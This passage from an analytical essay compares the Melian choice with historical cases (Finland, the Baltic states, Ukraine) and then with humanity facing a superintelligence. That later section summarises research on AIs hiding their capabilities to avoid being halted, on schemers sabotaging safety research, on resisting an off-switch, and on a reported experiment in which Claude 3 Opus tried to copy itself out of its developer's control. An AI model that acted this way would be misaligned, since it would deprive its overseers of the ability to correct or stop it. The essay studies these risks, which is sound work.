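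He explains the results by strategy. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla war or the bombing of cities, tries to break its will to fight. If both sides use the same approach, the stronger side keeps its full advantage. If they use opposite approaches, the war drags on, and the stronger side may tire of it. The French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces a table of the results from his 2005 book.

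| Strategies | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| Opposite approaches | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% |

The weaker side's 63.6% win rate in wars where the two sides used different approaches is based on only 14 victories. The weaker side also won about 35 wars in which both sides used the same approach, so a difference in approach can't explain most of its victories.

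Taken literally, Arreguín-Toft's theory favours Melos because the two sides used opposite approaches. He classes sieges and blockades as indirect attacks, and the Melians defended their walls directly. But delay helps the weaker side only if the stronger side loses patience first. Athens had besieged Scione for about two years, and its blockade of Melos was using up the Melians' food much faster than Athenian money.

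Guerrilla war was hardly possible on Melos. According to Arreguín-Toft, it requires a refuge such as mountains, forest or a friendly border, a population willing to supply the fighters, and an enemy with some restraint, since guerrillas leave their farms and families under its control. He gives the example of the Boers, settlers in southern Africa. After the British captured one of their capitals in 1900, their commanders met and were closely divided over surrender. Faith in British civility tipped them towards fighting on as guerrillas. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. Melians who hoped that defeat would be fairly mild took a similar risk and had far less room to hide.

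The difference in power was also far above his threshold of 5 to 1. By his measure, the United States and its allies outweighed North Vietnam by about 53 to 1. If Athens had only fifty times as many people as Melos and twenty times as many soldiers, the ratio by the same measure would be 500 to 1.

### Why the averages mislead

States that refuse a threat are not a random sample of those that receive one. Suppose a hundred weak states each receive an ultimatum. Twenty have mountains, allies or good armies, which give them a 30% chance of resisting successfully. The other eighty have a 5% chance. If only the first twenty refuse, six of them succeed, and a historian will report that resistance works 30% of the time. But if all hundred had refused, only ten would have succeeded. A state in the weaker group that relied on the historian's figure would overestimate its chances sixfold.

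The threatening side's choices also distort the record. Sechser reports a conclusion from Fearon's study of crises between states, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), that a great power's alliance with a smaller state can be associated with failures to deter attacks on it. Attackers who take the alliance seriously stay away, so those who start a crisis anyway are unusually hard to deter. Similarly, a strong state may get easy concessions without a formal threat, leaving mostly difficult cases in the record.

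Threats that work immediately are also less likely to be recorded. Sechser points out that the two most widely used databases of international conflict leave out encounters that never came close to fighting, so they may miss some of the most successful threats. His own collection excludes demands that nobody stated openly. The ancient record has the same gap. Thera seems to have joined the Athenian alliance quietly, and no account of its decision survives, whereas an account of the Melian refusal does.

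### Finland and the Baltic states

A more useful comparison is between states that received similar demands from the same power at about the same time. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union pressured Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, all of which had belonged to the Russian Empire. The historian Earl Ziemke recounts that Moscow coerced the three Baltic states within a week and a half, then turned to Finland on 12 October. The Baltic states signed treaties that let Soviet troops use bases on their soil.

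Stalin wanted Finland to give him a naval base at Hanko, several islands, rights to use Finnish ports, and a new border on the isthmus near Leningrad. The existing border was only about twenty miles from the city. Unlike the Melians, the Finns could bargain over the terms. Sechser describes months of offers and counteroffers in which Stalin softened some of his demands and Soviet negotiators pointed to islands on a map, asking whether Finland might give them up. The Finns would not concede enough, and the Soviet army invaded on 30 November.

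| | Finland | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in 1939 | Refused the main demands | Accepted Soviet bases |
| What followed | War until March 1940, and again in 1941–44 | New ultimatums and occupation in June 1940 |
| Lives | About 26,000 dead in the first war and 60,000 in the second | Few in 1939–40, but Soviet deportations of about 40,000 people in 1941 and 90,000 in 1949 |
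| Territory | About a tenth in 1940, and Petsamo in the far north in 1944 | All of it |
| Independence | Kept | Lost until 1991 |

Finland lost the war and gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, so it did worse by refusing than it would have under his stated terms. But refusing looks like a good decision compared with what happened to the Baltic states, which gave in and received a second set of demands eight months later. Their first concession had let Soviet garrisons inside their borders, which made the new demands almost impossible to refuse. Yielding might have weakened Finland in much the same way, because its main fortifications stood on the isthmus where Stalin wanted to move the border.

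Historians can't be sure that Stalin would have gone beyond his demands. Sechser presents him as bargaining for a wider defensive zone around Leningrad. But Ziemke writes that Stalin had always regarded the recovery of Finland and the Baltic states as essential to Soviet security, and had ordered plans for a "counterblow" against Finland in June, months before the demands. Quillette's *Stopped Cold* (2021) similarly describes him as trying to restore the old imperial border. If he did want all of Finland, then fighting and losing some land was better than yielding and probably losing everything, and even a small chance of success would have justified refusing.

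The evidence available to the Melians suggested that submitting was safer than refusing. Thera had joined the Athenian alliance and apparently survived, while Athens had killed the men of Scione after the city held out.

The comparison also doesn't show that the Baltic states should have fought. Finland had more people than any of them, vast forests and a winter that favoured its troops. If Estonia had fought in 1939, it might still have lost its independence, with many more dead. The later deaths are also hard to attribute to the decisions of 1939, because Germany occupied all three countries in 1941 and, with local collaborators, murdered most of their Jews.

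The historian Kimmo Rentola argues that political guile did as much as military strength to save Finland, according to History Today's review of *How Finland Survived Stalin*. The Soviet Union may have lost 127,000 soldiers in the war, and Stalin also worried that Britain, France or the United States might intervene. Finland could offer to end both problems by making peace.

### Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived the comparison with Melos. Reichberg, Tønnesson and Syse (2022), of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argued in *Right on Its Side, but Not Might?* that a just cause can become a trap when a country lacks the strength to win. They suggested that Ukraine negotiate while it fought, not surrender, and thought it might do as Finland had done, giving up some land but remaining independent and prosperous. They saw Ukraine's allies and bargaining power, which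 the Melians lacked, as a reason to negotiate.

Holtsmark (2023), in *Ukraine is not Melos*, replied that a compromise requires terms both sides might accept, and that nothing suggested Russia would give up the regions it had annexed unless it faced defeat. He warned that Russia would use a ceasefire to rebuild its army. He also pointed out that the Melians had received only an ultimatum. His point about acceptable terms applies to Finland too, since Stalin settled for less than the whole country only after the Finns had inflicted heavy losses on his army.

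Almost five years after the invasion, Ukraine is still independent and still fighting. Talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States in November 2026 produced a large prisoner exchange but no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). On 7 December the Kremlin said it had no plans for another round that year. A few days earlier, the European Commission had said that it and its partners were "fully prepared" for peace talks, according to Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026). Under Arreguín-Toft's method, the war so far counts as a Russian loss because it is unfinished. Whether refusing was worth it for Ukraine also depends on how many more people die and what Ukraine keeps in a settlement.

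### What Melos lacked

Finland and Ukraine both had room to retreat without losing the whole country. The Melians had one walled city on a small island, and the sea around it helped Athens, which had the fleet.

Both modern states also received help, which Melos did not. Volunteers and supplies reached Finland, and Reichberg and his colleagues note that Ukraine has received far more money and weapons than Finland did.

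The Finns also imposed heavy losses on their attacker. The Melians' two sorties did far less damage, and the siege probably cost Athens only about a twentieth of a year's revenue. Melos had neither favorable terrain nor outside aid, and it had only a little power to hurt its attacker.

Finland also asked for peace in time, after about three months, while its army was still fighting and the Soviet Union still had something to gain by settling. The Melians fought for longer and surrendered when they had nothing left to bargain with.

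## What does the Melian choice tell humanity about facing a far stronger AI?

Many AI researchers worry that humans will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain, and that its goals will conflict with ours. Humanity might then have to choose, as the Melians did, between submitting and resisting. Hardly anyone seems to have compared humanity with Melos, so this section builds the comparison from work on conflict between humans and AI.

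At present, humans are closer to the Athenians' position. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, describes current safety methods as an ultimatum in which designers tell an AI to adopt their values or be destroyed. She argues that this can work only if the designers keep a permanent advantage in information and physical power, and she doubts they can. If they lose it, humans will be the weaker side.

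### Why the two sides might fail to agree

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model to conflict between humans and AIs that have goals opposed to ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. He argues that the two sides might go to war even if both mostly act rationally.

One danger is that humans and AIs would disagree about who would win a war between them. The Melians could count the ships that had landed, but AI capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AIs would also have no earlier war to learn from, and they might analyse the same evidence very differently. Goldstein expects humans to be overconfident, because people who think of AI as an obedient tool may never consider that they could lose to it.

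AIs may also hide their strength. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI does better by appearing weak, as long as the drawbacks of hiding are small enough. This applies even to an AI that means no harm but values continuing to run. Athens wanted the Melians to see its army, whereas an AI that humans can still stop has the opposite incentive.

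Rapid shifts in power could also prevent a deal. AI capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes jump suddenly, and could grow faster if AIs improve themselves. An AI that accepts a modest share of resources today might demand more once it is stronger, so humans might attack while they can still win.

Suppose humans and an AI divide resources worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period destroys a fifth of the resources in both, and the winner takes the rest. If humans have a 90% chance of winning now, fighting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they wait, their chance falls to 10%. The AI could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so it would leave them at most 0.28. Even if it gave them everything in the first period, peace would be worth only 1.28 to them, less than fighting now. Both sides would do better by sharing the full 2 peacefully, but the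 AI can't commit to giving humans more later.

Some concessions would themselves shift power. Goldstein gives the example of an AI accepting an off-switch, which would weaken the AI much as opening the gates weakens a besieged city.

He also thinks that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies often limit their wars with what Schelling called focal points, obvious lines such as a coast or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, which each side expects the other to respect. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to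 do the same.

Athens and Melos shared customs, including the Greek principle of sparing people who surrendered unconditionally, but this didn't save the Melians. Goldstein, following Schelling, notes that such limits often depend on each side being able to retaliate in kind. The Melians had no Athenian city at their mercy, so Athens could break the custom without fearing the same treatment from them.

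Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and designing AIs to be more like humans. He also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, or a role in democratic politics. But he limits his argument to AI with roughly human power, because he thinks strategic models don't apply to dramatically stronger AIs, just as they don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills. His paper explains why humans might fight AIs before superintelligence arrives, but leaves open how a superintelligence would treat people who couldn't resist it.

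### What submission would be worth

The Athenian envoys told the Melians that Athens would gain by not destroying them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) makes a similar argument about a superintelligence that does not care about humans but wants what they produce.

He starts with an AI that humans can punish for stealing. It trades with them if the threat of punishment is credible. He then makes the AI too strong to punish but lets people move to a rival AI's area. If the AI is patient enough, it takes only as much as it can without driving them away. If people can't leave at all, a patient AI taxes them like a ruler who wants his subjects to keep working.

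Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything at once, *s* what it gets in each later period from people it has ruined, and *T* what it gets in each period by taxing them. Let *δ* be how much it values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. Taxing is at least as good for the AI as taking everything when

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, *δ* must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be very patient, so it would probably tax.

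In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People can then threaten to produce only what they need to survive, so the AI must compensate them in advance to get more. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape. The better outcomes could still be grim, since his argument also covers an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy because healthy slaves produce more.

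The argument depends on *T* being larger than *s*, meaning that the AI earns less once it has ruined its human workers. If it could use their land and energy itself and earn 50 in every later period, it would take everything, however patient it was. Athens was in a similar position at Melos, where it could replace the islanders with its own settlers.

Thompson replies that even an AI better than humans at everything could gain by leaving simple work to them and using its own time for harder tasks, a principle economists call comparative advantage. The essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objects that this principle didn't save horses from slaughter once cars arrived. It also didn't make peaceful trade the most profitable choice for Europeans in the Americas, because Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than their land.

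Mohseni quantifies the objection. If an AI that doesn't care about humans could produce 70% as much without their help as with it, it would give up at most 30% of all resources to keep that help. If people need 20% to live as well as they did before AI, a deal can benefit both sides. Once the AI can produce more than 80% as much alone, it would give up less than people need, so no such deal is possible. Even before then, an AI with a strong bargaining position might give people only enough to keep them working.

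A superintelligence would also struggle to make credible promises. Thompson points out that rulers have sometimes limited their own powers to encourage their subjects to invest, and that an AI might do the same. But the AI would have this reason to keep its promise only while it needed what people produce. Mohseni adds that any law protecting humans after that would need an enforcer, either another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself. Athens had some reason to keep its word to Melos because other islands were watching, but a superintelligence without rivals might not need anyone else's trust.

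Neutrality might be easier to obtain from an AI than it was from Athens. The Athenian envoys rejected it because of how a free Melos would look to their subjects, and a superintelligence might have no subjects. Mohseni accepts that humans would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But an AI with open-ended goals could always use more land and energy, and it could deprive people of both simply by outbidding them.

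### Resistance when defeat may mean extinction

If submission is bearable and safe, the break-even formula makes resistance a much worse bet for humanity than it was for Melos. With independence worth 1, submission 0.2 and destruction −1, a Melian needed a 60% chance of success to justify resisting. Human extinction would also prevent all future generations, so someone might value it at −10. They would then need a 93% chance of success, or 99% if they valued extinction at −100.

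But people who submitted to a superintelligence might die anyway. Let *u* be the chance that it destroys humanity after a surrender, and suppose that failed resistance always means extinction. With *p* as the chance of success, *x* as the value of a submission that people survive and *d* as the value of extinction, resistance is the better choice when

*p* > (1 − *u*)(*x* − *d*)/(1 − *d*).

If extinction is worth −10 and *u* is 50%, the chance needed falls from 93% to 46%. If *u* is 95%, it falls to about 5%. The worse extinction is, the closer the condition comes to *p* > 1 − *u*, so the choice comes to depend almost entirely on which course gives humanity the better chance of surviving. Long odds would be a good reason to submit only if the AI was likely to spare people.

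People who submitted to a superintelligence might also have less hope of becoming free later than the Melians would have had. After submitting, the Melians could have waited for Athens to lose a war, which it did twelve years later. A superintelligence that kept improving might never meet a stronger opponent. Submission would then be worth less to people than to Melians who loved freedom equally, though it could still be far better than extinction.

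Humans could improve their odds by keeping the ability to hurt an AI or withhold something it needs. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them as well off as before only if these two kinds of leverage together are worth more to it than the resources people need. Once the AI can do without people, their only leverage is the harm they can cause, which becomes negligible if the AI's output grows much faster than their ability to disrupt it. Melos had this problem too, since Athens could easily sustain the siege. A known policy of refusing threats wouldn't help either if the AI would gain by attacking whether or not people gave in.

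### Rival AIs in Sparta's place

People might hope that another AI would protect them, as the Melians hoped that Sparta would. Thompson's model offers some support, because an AI that takes too much would lose its workers to a rival. But he admits that the AIs might collude, or that one might become far stronger than the rest.

Mohseni thinks competition would help only for a time. Rival AIs might bid for human labour, but none would offer more than the labour was worth to it, and that value would fall to nothing as the AIs learned to do without people. A rival that didn't need humans might be as cautious about helping them as Sparta was about helping Melos. It might also rescue people in order to rule them, as Lysander did with many of the cities he took from Athens.

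An AI that cared about humans would be a more reliable protector, but competition could put it at a disadvantage. It couldn't use the resources it left to people for its own growth, so AIs that left nothing would spread faster unless somebody penalised them. In Mohseni's model, if caring AIs leave people 10% of their resources and monitors catch half of the AIs that leave nothing, the penalty for each one caught must be at least 20% of its resources to keep such AIs from spreading.

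If the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch, fewer of them do their job as offenders multiply. With a penalty of 40%, the caring AIs die out once offenders exceed half the population. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside that population. A single friendly AI wouldn't be enough, because every AI with substantial resources would have to care about people or face reliable penalties.

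### Making deals while humans still hold power

Melos had no treaty with Sparta when the Athenian fleet arrived. Some AI safety researchers want humans to seek help earlier, by offering deals to AIs that are still too weak to take over but are misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with what their developers want.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical AI that secretly sabotages safety research but has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. The AI expects a more capable AI with different goals to replace it, so it may gain more if humans stay in charge than if a later AI takes over. Its developer offers to donate to a foundation that will pursue the AI's interests within safe limits. In return, the AI reveals how it is misaligned, stops its sabotage and reports security flaws. The foundation would hold most of the money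 until humans could check whether the AI had honored the deal.

Mohseni's work supports acting early, because a commitment negotiated later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power and would have to bind an AI that might be able to outthink whoever enforced it. The Melians made a similar point when they warned Athens that fair dealing would protect it if its empire ever fell. Sekatskaya goes further and proposes a social contract with AIs, arguing that coercion teaches them to deceive. She cites an experiment in which the AI model Claude 3 Opus tried to copy itself out of its developer's control in 35–80% of cases under one set of conditions, and in 0.5% when it had no information about a new training objective.

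Humans would first have to make their promises believable. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AIs are very vulnerable to deception because humans have so much control over them. AIs also can't own property or enforce a contract in court. An AI might reasonably fear that an offer is another test, or that its developer will take the money back.

The evidence that paying AIs works is weak. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which researchers let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of deceiving them, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money had no more effect than a chance to take its objections to the person responsible for model welfare at Anthropic, its developer. The experiment suggests that some AIs will accept an alternative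 to deception, but not that they do so for the money.

The LessWrong post *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* raises further doubts:

- An AI company can't commit future generations, or even its own government, to giving an AI a share of the future.
- There may be only a short period, or none, when an AI is dangerous enough to be worth paying but still weak enough to accept what people can offer.
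- People can check whether an AI has revealed real sabotage, but they can't easily check a promise not to take over.

The post concludes that none of these problems rules out every deal, and favours quick payments for things people can verify. Even those could have bad side effects. Transformer warns that an AI might scheme so that it can later sell the evidence.

Legal rights could make promises to AIs easier to enforce, but they also carry risks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that granting AIs rights could let their numbers grow explosively and irreversibly. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights need not prevent humans from shutting down a dangerous AI.

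The strongest argument is therefore for small deals that give people evidence of misalignment early enough to act on it. These deals offer much less protection against an AI that is already strong enough to take over. Redwood Research acknowledges that a powerful AI with large ambitions might ignore the offer or demand a substantial share of control over the future.

### What the Melians could not do

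The Melians had no part in Athens's rise and couldn't have prevented it. Humans are building the AIs that might one day threaten them, and can still slow down or stop. In Mohseni's model, they should do so if they expect a worse bargain from a stronger AI than the one they already have. But stopping could also deprive them of a better future, if an AI would have treated them well and they had no way to know it. He advises against basing the decision on capability alone, since that would give capable AIs a reason to hide what they can do.

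Humans can also try to shape what an AI wants, whereas the Melians could only argue with people whose aims were already fixed. Mohseni asks how much an AI that no longer needs humans would have to care about them to leave them as well off as before. He measures care as the weight *α*, from 0 to 1, that it gives to human welfare instead of its own goal, and finds that

*α* ≥ *κx*/(*κx* + *b*).

Here *κ* is how much the AI can achieve for its own goal with each unit of resources, *x* is the share of resources that people need, and *b* is their welfare before AI, which is about 0.63 in his model. If people need a tenth of the resources, the AI must give their welfare a weight of at least 61% when *κ* is 10 and at least 99.4% when *κ* is 1,000.

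The exact percentages depend on the units Mohseni chose. The required weight approaches 100% only if, as the AI's abilities grow, extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with their value to people. If its goals were easy to satisfy, it could care less about people and still leave them what they need. Developers can therefore try to make a superintelligence safer to live under either by making it care more about people or by making it want less for itself.

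Not everyone shares this opportunity equally. A few companies and governments make most of the decisions about advanced AI, much as a small group of Melian leaders decided for their city. Mohseni gives an example in which a small group controls something the AI needs. The group stays well off until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else has to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier. People in such a group might accept risks that the rest would refuse.

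Humans might also never receive an ultimatum. Athens sent envoys because it could gain from a surrender, and the Melians knew when they had to decide. An AI that hid its abilities until it no longer needed people would have little reason to offer them terms. By then, people would already have made their most important choices, which were whether to build it and what goals to give it.
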